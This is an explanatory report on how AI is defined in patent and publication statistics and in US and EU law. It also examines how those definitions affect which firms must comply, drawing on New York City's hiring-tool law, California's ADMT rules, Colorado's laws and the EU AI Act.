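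The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the US federal agency that measures research, publishes two charts of patent families that use different definitions of AI, as their notes show. *Priority patent families granted in artificial intelligence* (2026) covers all families and uses a 2025 list of technology areas to decide what counts as AI. *International priority patent families granted, by technology and selected country or economy* (2026) uses the 2024 list, although both charts belong to the same edition of the agency's indicators. Dividing the second chart's figure for China by the first chart's, to find the share of its AI inventions that reach foreign patent offices, would mix the two definitions.

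### Citations favour the United States

China has the most AI patents, but the United States leads when analysts weight patents by how often later patents cite them. American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents, according to CIW's account of the index. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of patents from 2010 to 2023, found the same pattern. It also found that Europe had a small share of patents but some signs of high quality.

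Fang and colleagues measured how much each country builds on the other's patents, using an index that adjusts for the number of patents available to cite. If Chinese AI patents made 400 citations to a stock of 4 million American patents and 600 to a stock of 3 million Chinese ones, that would be 100 citations per million American patents and 200 per million Chinese ones, giving an index of 0.5. A value of 1 would mean Chinese inventors drew equally on both countries' patents. On this index, Chinese AI patents rely on American work more than other Chinese patents do, and American AI patents rely on Chinese work less than other American patents do.

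Citation counts favour older patents. In Hötte and colleagues' data, citations arrived on average nine to ten years after the grant. China's office moved ahead in annual AI grants only in 2020, so most of its patents have had little time to collect citations. Patent offices also differ in their citation practices. The American lead in citations is good evidence about the influence of inventions from the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about those of the past few years.

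Researchers can estimate a patent's value soon after it is granted by measuring how its owner's share price moves around the grant date. Fang and colleagues used this method and found that AI patents were worth more than other patents in both China and the United States, which counts against the view that Chinese firms take out AI patents only to collect subsidies. The average patent was worth more in the United States, but American stock markets are also larger. The method covers only listed companies, so it misses the universities and many of the state-owned firms that are prominent in Chinese AI patenting.

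### Counting research papers

The number of AI papers also depends on the definition used. A keyword search counts any paper that contains a listed phrase, even a crop study that mentions deep learning once. Another method trains a classifier on papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work and choose subject categories for it, such as machine learning or computer vision. The classifier learns from what specialists file under those categories, so it may miss AI used in medicine or farming.

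The method used to identify AI papers can change which country leads. Suppose country A publishes 300 papers on AI methods and 700 that apply AI in other fields, and country B publishes 400 and 300. A keyword search that finds all these papers gives A 59% of the total. A classifier that finds every methods paper but only a fifth of the applied ones counts 440 for A and 460 for B, so A's share falls to 49% and B leads. The size of the effect in real data is uncertain, but it should be largest for countries that publish a lot of applied work.

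Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a program that falls between the two. The program looks for exact matches with a catalogue of 15,000 computer science topics, then uses the meaning of words to infer related topics. It covers only English-language computer science papers in OpenAlex, an open database. By this measure, AI papers grew from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 40.9% of all computer science papers.

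China produced 17.8% of the 2024 papers, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%. The database does not record a country for another 39.3%. Leaving those out raises China's share to 29% and the American share to 12%. China stays ahead of the United States unless American papers outnumber Chinese ones among the unknowns by more than a quarter of that group. The American share fell by 3 percentage points in the same year that the unknown group jumped, so missing records may explain part of the fall.

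Sources also credit joint work differently. If two Americans and one Chinese researcher write a paper together, the AI Index counts it once for each country. NCSES would split an international patent family with the same mix of inventors, giving two-thirds to the United States and one-third to China. Counting joint work in full for each country raises the totals of countries that collaborate most.

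China also leads in total citations to AI papers, with 20.6% in 2024 against 12.6% for the United States. The United States leads only among the year's 100 most-cited papers, with 46 to China's 41, compared with 64 to China's 33 in 2021. Joint papers count for both countries here too, and the list can still change as citations build up, so a gap of five papers could easily close or reverse. The index covers only papers in English, so it omits what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese. Including that work would probably widen China's lead in the number of papers but barely change the top 100, since few researchers outside China could read and cite it.

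## How have laws defined AI, and what does each definition include?

A law needs a single definition of AI, whereas researchers who count patents can apply four and publish all the results. Most definitions in American and European law are based on a five-part list that the US Congress passed in 2018 or a sentence that the OECD adopted in 2019 and rewrote in 2023.

### The five-part American list

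Congress put its five-part definition of AI in section 238(g) of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2019, one of the yearly laws that set US military policy. Stanford Law School's *Mapping Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy* (2019) counts the five parts as separate definitions, and a system has to fit only one. The table condenses the text in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, an entry in a catalogue of AI definitions.

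| What the system is or does | What this brings in |
|---|---|
| Works in varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from data | Self-driving vehicles, and any program that improves with more data |
| Solves tasks that need human-like perception, thought, planning, learning, communication or physical action | Speech recognition, route planning, many robots |
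| Aims to think or act like a human | Chatbots, and neural networks, which the clause names |
| Is a set of techniques, such as machine learning, for approximating a cognitive task | Methods as well as finished products |
| Aims to act rationally | Software agents and robots that pursue goals |

The list in section 238 mixes technique, likeness to humans and function. A system has to match only one item, so the overlaps do no harm, but the items are very broad. Read literally, the first one covers a thermostat, which works in unpredictable weather without human oversight. Congress could accept this breadth because section 238 coordinated AI work inside the Defense Department and put no duties on private companies, so including too much would create only some extra paperwork for officials.

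Congress may not have meant the list to last. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), the same section required the Defense Secretary to produce a definition by 13 August 2019, but the government still had no official one that November. The 2020 executive order that created the federal use-case inventories still adopted the list, as did the White House budget office's 2024 and 2025 memos. The 2024 memo also has an exclusion for rule-following automation that the statute lacks.

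Legislators now tend to add to section 238's five-part definition of AI instead of editing it. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which a House member proposed in June 2026, would add a definition of "artificial general intelligence" to the section. The term would mean AI systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, including cyber offence, persuasion and self-improvement. The amendment would not change the wording of the five parts, so the new term would still depend on the existing definition of AI.

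### The OECD's sentence and its copies

Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces the OECD's 2019 definition, which described an AI system as a machine-based system that could make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives that people had set. It added that AI systems operate with varying levels of autonomy. The definition did not mention learning or reasoning, so a thermostat fits it. A person sets 20 degrees, and the device decides when to switch on the boiler to warm the room.

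Congress copied this almost word for word in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. The definition, at 15 USC 9401(3) in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024), drops the sentence on autonomy and adds that AI systems use their inputs to perceive environments, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options. If all three steps are required, the thermostat isn't AI, because it has a sensor but builds no model. But the steps come in a separate sentence that may only describe how AI systems usually work, in which case the thermostat still counts.

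The same statute defines machine learning as an application of AI in which systems learn from data "without being explicitly programmed". A spreadsheet does this in a small way when it runs a regression (fits a formula to past data), so it is hard to exclude regression from the American definition.

In 2023, Executive Order 14110 adopted the statute's definition of AI and added a broader term, "AI system", for any software, hardware or tool that operated "in whole or in part using AI". That would include a payroll package with one AI feature. A new president revoked the order in January 2025, but the statute remains in force.

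In November 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system. The system's objectives could now be "explicit or implicit", which covers unwritten goals that it learns from training data. The OECD added "content" to the list of outputs, so that programs that write text or draw pictures plainly qualified, and noted that some systems keep adapting after deployment. Most importantly, it replaced the requirement that a system "can" make predictions or decisions with the requirement that it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate" them. This seems to exclude a machine whose every step people fixed in advance.

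At least four US states have adopted versions of the revised wording. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, Illinois's 2024 law on AI in employment and Texas's 2025 AI law all define AI as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, without mentioning autonomy. California adopted a single definition across several of its codes in 2024 and used the same wording in its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53. California's version keeps the reference to autonomy but drops the list of typical outputs.

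References to autonomy are common elsewhere. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of definitions, finds them in South Korea's AI law, a Chinese national standard and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

### Why the EU dropped its list of techniques

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's definition of AI covered software that produced outputs such as predictions or decisions for human-defined objectives and was developed with at least one technique listed in an annex. The annex had three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based approaches; and statistical, search and optimisation methods.

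The Commission's case for the annex was legal certainty, and it would have had the power to update the list as methods changed.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin, 2026) describes the objections to the annex. The main complaint was that it would have covered much conventional software, since ordinary programs also use statistics and optimisation. Other critics worried that new techniques would appear faster than the Commission could update the list. These complaints are compatible, because the annex could have been too wide in 2021 and too narrow ten years later.

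The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, removed the annex in a compromise draft and moved the techniques into two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. One recital named logistic regression, a standard way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, as a form of machine learning.

Article 3(1) of the final 2024 Act closely follows the OECD's revised definition. Recital 12 still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable inference, but it no longer mentions logistic regression. Parts of the 2021 list therefore remain as a guide to interpretation. A court can treat a new technique as AI without an amendment to an annex, but developers have lost the certainty that the Commission wanted to give them.

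The Act also required the European Commission to explain the definition. The Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* in February 2025 and formally adopted them on 29 July. The guidelines break Article 3(1) into seven elements.

| Element of Article 3(1) | The Commission's reading | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software, including quantum and biological computers | No software at all |
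| Varying levels of autonomy | Can produce an output by itself, even if a person types in the data | Wholly manual systems |
| May adapt after deployment | Optional | Nothing |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that a developer wrote, or that arise from training data | Almost nothing |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Learns from data or reasons from encoded knowledge, mainly while people build it | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
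| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad kinds of output, which ordinary software can also produce | Very little |
| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Has an active effect, including on digital spaces | Unclear |

The law firm Linklaters discusses the last element in its note *EU*, questioning what an "active impact" could mean beyond producing an output. Poretschkin cites the legal scholar Hacker's conclusion that only the capability to infer separates AI from conventional software. The table supports this, because conventional programs can satisfy every other row.

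### What the Commission excluded, and the objections

The Commission named four groups of systems that fall outside the definition even though some of them "infer" in a narrow sense.

The definition excludes four kinds of system. The first improves or speeds up established mathematical methods, such as a machine-learning model that approximates cloud behaviour in a weather simulation, or one that predicts network traffic so that a satellite can allocate its bandwidth. The second does basic data processing, including database searches, sales dashboards and spreadsheets without AI features. The third uses classical heuristics, which are hand-written shortcuts for problems too large to solve exactly. The fourth makes simple predictions, such as forecasting that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average.

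The sentence on regression attracted most of the criticism. The Commission excludes systems that improve or accelerate well-established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression". It reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Recital 12 supports the opposite view, because it describes the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing.

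Poretschkin adds the mathematical objection that fitting a regression is itself an optimisation, as is training any machine-learning model, and generally has nothing to do with accelerating other optimisation methods. Read literally, then, the Commission's sentence excludes a program that helps to compute regressions faster, but not the regressions themselves. Most readers have still taken it to exclude regression, because the Commission goes on to refer to "those models".

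In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that the EU AI Act often still covers regression. The guidelines exempt systems whose self-adjustment improves only their computing performance, not how they reach decisions. A logistic regression that helps decide who receives public assistance adjusts a decision-making model, so in the ICCL's view the Act covers it.

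Other parts of the guidelines are hard to reconcile. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques but excludes a chess program that works by search. It gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules written by doctors, as a prominent example of AI, but later refers to certain "non-AI medical device expert systems". Linklaters objects that "logic-based" has no clear meaning, since all computer programs use logic. Technology's Legal Edge's *How many neurons must a system compute* (2025) calls the line between simple statistical models and neural networks arbitrary, because both can perform nearly identical computations. The article overstates its case by saying that the guidelines also exclude rule-based expert systems, but its point about statistical models holds.

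The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. Length of use is a poor guide to risk, because a refused loan is just as serious when it comes from a scorecard, a method lenders have used for decades.

There is a good argument for excluding regression. Recital 12 excludes "simpler traditional software", and regression is older than computers. If every fitted line counted as AI, the Act would extend to ordinary accounting and laboratory work. During the Commission's consultation, industry representatives repeatedly questioned whether logistic regression was AI. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, reported that the Commission had been asked to exclude it. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) expected companies to welcome the exclusion but found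 no obvious logic behind the guidelines' examples.

The guidelines weaken the argument about cost, because the Commission notes in them that the vast majority of AI systems face no obligations under the Act, which concentrates on prohibited practices, high-risk uses and some transparency duties. An accountant's trend line would therefore face no obligations even if it counted as AI. The exclusion matters mainly for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, where critics most want coverage. In the Commission's consultation on draft guidelines for high-risk systems, the digital rights group CDT Europe opposed exempting regression because the method can affect fundamental rights in lending, insurance pricing and welfare, according to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission's draft guidance*. The Commission has not withdrawn the sentence, which appears in the version it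 formally adopted in July 2025.

### Six systems under six definitions

The differences between the definitions are easiest to see when they are applied to particular systems. The regression in the table is a spreadsheet formula that forecasts a shop's sales from past months. The tax calculator applies rates and allowances set by officials. The chess engine looks several moves ahead and scores positions with a formula written by a programmer. The spam filter learned from emails labelled by people. The thermostat switches a boiler on and off around a chosen temperature. "Arguable" means the wording supports either answer.

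| System | US list, 2019 | OECD, 2019 | US Act, 2020 | OECD, 2023 | EU proposal, 2021 | EU Act with guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet regression | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | No, but disputed |
| Tax calculator | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No | Arguable | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | No, but disputed |
| Spam filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
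| Thermostat | Arguable | Yes | Arguable | No | No | No |
| Large language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every definition counts both the spam filter and the language model as AI. The definitions of 2019 and 2020 do not mention content, but they still cover a language model because it predicts the next piece of text. The definitions do not distinguish between the two, so laws about frontier models add a threshold of training compute.

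Whether each of the other four systems counts as AI depends on the definition's wording. The 2021 proposal clearly covers the regression because it lists statistical approaches, but the guidelines probably exclude it. It is unclear whether the older texts cover the tax calculator, because working out a bill may not be a "decision" or require "human-like" thought. The 2021 proposal is also unclear about the calculator, because encoded tax rules resemble a knowledge-based system. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules people wrote, which rules out the calculator.

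*AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), a guide for software developers, applies the same reasoning to a compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run. A compiler may be far more complicated than a spam filter and still not be AI. The guide also reports the opposing view that the Act should cover complex rule-based systems because they can be just as opaque as AI.

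The chess engine is the oddest case. Chess was a standard problem for early AI researchers, and both American definitions cover or arguably cover a program that plays it, but the Commission treats such a program as ordinary software. The definitions disagree only about traditional engines. The strongest engines now score positions with a neural network, and they are AI under all six definitions. A thermostat that learns a household's habits would also change from "no" to "yes" in the EU column.

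### What "infers" leaves open

The word "infers" could plausibly cover any system shaped even partly by data, or only systems whose structure is shaped by data. Poretschkin sorts learning systems into levels to show where these readings differ.

At level 0, people specify everything. At level 1, people choose the formula and an algorithm estimates its numbers from data, as in a plain regression. At level 2, the algorithm also uses data to select from options that people listed, such as which variables to include. At level 3, the algorithm builds the structure itself from data, as when it grows a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions. At level 4, which includes neural networks, the algorithm also learns from data how to represent the system's inputs.

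If the Commission meant to exclude regression, the definition excludes level 1 and includes levels 3 and 4, while level 2 is uncertain. If fitting numbers to data is enough to "derive" a model in recital 12's sense, the definition includes level 1 and above but not level 0. Poretschkin's scheme leaves out logic- and knowledge-based systems, so it doesn't help classify expert systems or the chess engine.

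A credit scoring experiment shows how much can depend on this. Poretschkin built two scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. Both used logistic regression to set the points an applicant gets for each answer, for instance about income or past late payments. They differed in how the answers were grouped into categories. For the first scorecard, an algorithm chose the variables and the cut-off points between categories, such as income bands. For the second, people made those choices by hand, using summary statistics.

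The two scorecards performed almost identically. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, the automated scorecard rated the defaulter as riskier 85.2% of the time, and the manual one 85.0%. Both had effectively the same categories for one variable, the number of payments made 30 to 59 days late. Yet the automated scorecard reaches level 3, so it counts as AI under either reading, while the manual one is at level 1 and may fall outside the Act.

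A lender could avoid the high-risk rules by having staff set a scorecard's cut-offs by hand, with a small loss of accuracy. An applicant who was refused a loan would be no better off, but a person would have reviewed each cut-off, which gives some protection against the unexplained patterns that worry regulators. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, however, concerns how a system came to produce its outputs, so a court that followed it closely would have little room to consider that review.

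State courts in the US have even less guidance on what counts as AI. Colorado, Illinois and Texas copied the verb "infers" from the OECD's definition, but they have no recital like the EU's that excludes human-written rules, and no guidelines on simple statistical models. An Illinois employer that ranks job applicants with a regression can argue that it uses AI or that it doesn't.

### What "varying levels of autonomy" adds

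The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" excludes very little. Recital 12 requires only "some degree of independence" from human involvement, which the Commission reads as excluding systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs someone to type in the data still meets this requirement if no person controls or exactly specifies its output.

Poretschkin points out that the phrase can mean two things. If autonomy means automation, ordinary software has it too, so the phrase cannot help to distinguish AI. If it means producing outputs that people did not specify in advance, it comes close to the capability to infer, which the definition already requires. This may be why dropping the phrase from the Colorado, Illinois and Texas definitions seems to have changed nothing of substance.

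Once a system is in scope, the Commission tells providers to consider its level of autonomy when they design human oversight. For example, a scorecard that rejects applicants automatically needs more supervision than one that advises a loan officer.

### Rulings and clarifications in 2025 and 2026

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. The Court's first two cases on the Act both come from a court in Sofia. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes one of them, a telecoms company's claim against a customer who did not pay his bills (the official notice is the Court's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). The customer argues that the company's automatic calculation of fees comes under Article 86, which gives people a right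 to an explanation of certain decisions involving AI. The fee program may be very like the tax calculator, so a decision on whether the Act covers it could be the first authoritative ruling on rule-based software.

The other case, C-245/25, concerns software that a court-appointed expert used to prepare a report. According to EU Law Radar, the expert had adapted the program to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Bulgarian court asks, among other things, whether the Act's high-risk category covers a program that "generates automated outcomes".

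Both cases may leave the definition unsettled. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) wrote in late May 2026 that both were pending and that neither could succeed under Article 86 yet, because of timing and other structural problems. The Court could answer on those grounds without deciding what AI is.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026 to simplify it, changes the meaning of "safety component" but leaves the definition in Article 3(1) as it was. It also brings back a list of techniques for a different purpose. A new annex gives codes to types of AI, so that the organisations that test high-risk systems can show which types they are competent to assess. One code covers symbolic AI, expert systems and systems based on "search and optimisation", others cover machine learning by type of data, and one covers emerging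 technologies, including AI agents. The Commission can update the codes itself, as it had wanted to do with the 2021 annex. The codes do not determine what counts as AI, but they imply that some search-based systems are AI, which seems to weaken the case for the Commission's exclusion of the chess engine.

The same amendment delays the rules for credit scoring and most other listed high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. Outside the public sector, the rules will cover a system already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly. A lender with an established scorecard may therefore not need to know for years whether its regression counts as AI. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, so a dispute over one of them could test the definition sooner.

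## How much does a change of definition change who must comply?

Governments rarely publish how many firms an AI law covers. The best evidence comes from New York City, where researchers searched for documents that a law on hiring software requires employers to publish. California and Colorado rewrote their rules before anyone had to comply, and the EU has only estimates of how many AI systems its strictest rules will cover.

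Few firms may appear to comply with a law because its definition leaves out tools that legislators meant to cover. Firms may also be ignoring the law because nobody enforces it, or few of them may use such tools.

### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it each year for bias by sex and race, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. According to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023), the definition covers only tools that derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, produce a simple output such as a score, and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion.

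The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote rules to clarify the definition. Under these rules, a tool is covered only if a computer chooses at least some of the model's inputs and how much each one counts. The department dropped another condition, about how developers refine a model, which made this part of the definition slightly wider. But according to the National Law Review, it did not change its narrow test for "substantially assist or replace". The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

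Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight in its decisions and gives four other criteria 17.5% each. The law applies because the score outweighs each of the other criteria. A second employer gives the same tool's score 45%, but the law does not apply because an interview gets the other 55%. Applicants cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell which employer has to publish an audit.

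*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts and on the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil society groups often asked the department to delete the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and the department did. Groves and colleagues conclude that lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They base this on interviews, not a count of companies, and some of them had submitted comments themselves.

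### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, looked for the audits at 391 employers, sampled at random from a list made up largely of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and job pages as applicants would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask what they had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

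Nobody knows how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. If only those 14 did, every covered employer complied, but if half of the 267 did, about one in ten of them complied. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one the law does not cover. They list seven possible reasons for finding nothing.

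| Why the search found nothing | What it suggests | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | Few real cases | Software vendors' customer lists |
| It decided that its tool was outside the law | A narrow definition | Records of how much weight the score gets |
| It does not know about the law | Weak enforcement | A survey of employers |
| It is still looking for an auditor | A new law | Another search a year later |
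| It had an audit done but kept it private | Weak enforcement | Auditors' client records |
| It sent notices to applicants by email or post | A limit of the search | Test applications |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | A limit of the search | A central register |

Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have had no such tool, and others may have considered theirs exempt. One company said that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reported employers avoiding the tools because of the law. The law itself may therefore explain part of the low count.

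Many large employers probably use hiring software. NYU Langone Health, a hospital group, asked for an exemption in a comment on the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* page. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 jobs in a year and said it needed data analytics to process them.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 44 reports they found included audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. That figure overstates how many the law covers, because a firm can use such software just to store CVs.

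The clearest sign that the definition is not the only cause is that many audits appear not to have been renewed. An employer may not use a tool whose last audit is more than a year old. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 audit reports for 2023, but follow-ups from 2024 for only 13. The organisations behind the other 12 had already published an audit under the law, so most probably did not consider themselves exempt. However, some may have stopped using the tool, and software vendors, who also publish audits, have no duty to renew them.

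Employers also have a reason to hide audits. An auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. US federal regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, so publishing such a ratio could help someone sue the employer. The city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and Wright and colleagues point out that a discrimination case can cost far more. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A wider definition would not get these audits posted, because the law already covered the tools.

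### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings, published in December 2025. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

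This is strong evidence of weak enforcement, but only among employers that had accepted they were covered. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits. The Comptroller's comparison therefore does not show how many other employers should have published an audit. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

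The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to look for violations that nobody had reported. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, had told the city council that the department received few complaints and was not an expert in AI. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance because most test calls were misrouted and applicants rarely know how an employer used their score.

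Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer gives the result. This would cover some scores that recruiters barely read, but an outsider could check whether the law applied. A smaller change would require every employer with a scoring tool to file a short statement of whether it considers the tool covered, and why. The city could then check a random sample of the claimed exemptions, which would separate the effect of the definition from the effect of non-compliance.

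### How California narrowed its rule during 2025

California's privacy regulator also had to decide how much human involvement should exempt a tool. In November 2024 it proposed rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), a category defined by a system's role in decisions, whether or not the system is AI. The draft covered technology that helped people make decisions as well as technology that replaced human decision-makers. After broad criticism and a call for caution from the governor, the agency published a narrower version in May 2025.

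The final wording covers technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making (Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business's technology falls outside the definition if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog objected that consumers' right to opt out now seemed to apply only where software fully replaces human judgement. The definition is slightly broader than that, because it still covers software whose reviewer lacks the training or authority to change the result.

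The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) reports that the agency deleted its definition of "artificial intelligence" as no longer necessary. The agency also stopped requiring a risk assessment just because a business profiles people for behavioural advertising, but it still requires one for some automated monitoring of job applicants, students and workers.

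The definition still covers a wide range of technology. The employment law firm Littler notes that it may include even a simple program that screens out applicants without a required certificate. New York's rules would exclude that program because a person chose the screening criterion.

The agency's director, Tom Kemp, indicated that the final changes had reduced the projected economic impact on businesses, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*. That reduction does not show how many firms the new definition removed from the rules' scope, because the agency also lightened the duties. For example, it gave businesses until 2028 to 2030 to complete their first cybersecurity audits and simplified their risk assessments. If 1,000 firms would have paid $20,000 each, the $20 million total could halve because 500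 firms left the scope or because all 1,000 paid half as much. To isolate the effect of the definition, the agency would have to apply the old and new definitions to the same firms while keeping the duties fixed.

Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT rules, so weak enforcement cannot yet explain low coverage. After that, many firms may claim exemption because a person reviews each decision. The agency could test these claims by asking how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result. A reviewer who handles 60 applicants an hour and never changes the software's result is probably not analysing its output.

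### Colorado replaced its law before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act regulated "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job or a loan. The Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored it, called the earlier law "pretty aggressive" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

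The new law covers ADMT that "materially influence[s]" decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a narrowing from all high-risk AI to tools used for these decisions. Morrison Foerster (2026), another law firm, finds that the law still applies broadly. This second reading is more convincing, because the 2024 Act's coverage already depended on a system's role in such decisions. The new term could even cover some tools that the old one missed, since a company may no longer be able to argue that its scoring formula is not AI because it does not "infer" anything.

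Exemptions and special provisions also affect who must comply, so a count of covered tools would not show how many organisations face the full set of duties. Holland & Knight (2026) lists new accommodations for health organisations, insurers, creditors, schools and universities subject to federal privacy law, and federally regulated medical devices.

The duties changed more than the definition did. The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on transparency, documentation and consumer rights. An employer that uses a scoring tool could fall under both laws and have much less to do under the new one.

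Nobody ever had to comply with Colorado's 2024 AI Act, so its measured coverage was zero regardless of how many firms used the tools it addressed. Its replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warns that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

The table applies the three definitions to an employer that uses software to screen applicants. The recruiter in the middle rows understands the score and is free to overrule it.

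| How the employer decides | New York City | California | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained model scores applicants and automatically rejects the lowest | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter reviews every file but gives the model's score the most weight | Covered | Not covered | Probably covered |
| A recruiter gives the score 45% of the weight and an interview 55% | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable |
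| Software automatically rejects anyone without a required certificate | Not covered | Probably covered | Arguable |

Fully automated rejection by a trained model is the only case that all three laws clearly cover. An employer that hires in all three places and uses one tool the same way in each could have to comply in some but not others.

### How many EU systems are high-risk?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some regulated products. A system must first count as AI under the Act's general definition, so the high-risk share depends on both that definition and the high-risk criteria. In 2021 the European Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk.

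appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested that expectation while the EU was still negotiating the law. The German organisation classified 106 AI systems used in business, working from the drafts by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% low-risk. The other 40% were unclear, so the true share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Most of the doubtful cases concerned critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

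The 18% figure alone does not prove the Commission wrong. Even a random sample of 106 systems would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The unclear cases matter more than this margin, because the total would be 28% if only a quarter of them were high-risk. The sample was also not random, and the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* states that its systems come mainly from industry and that the data are biased towards Germany and the EU.

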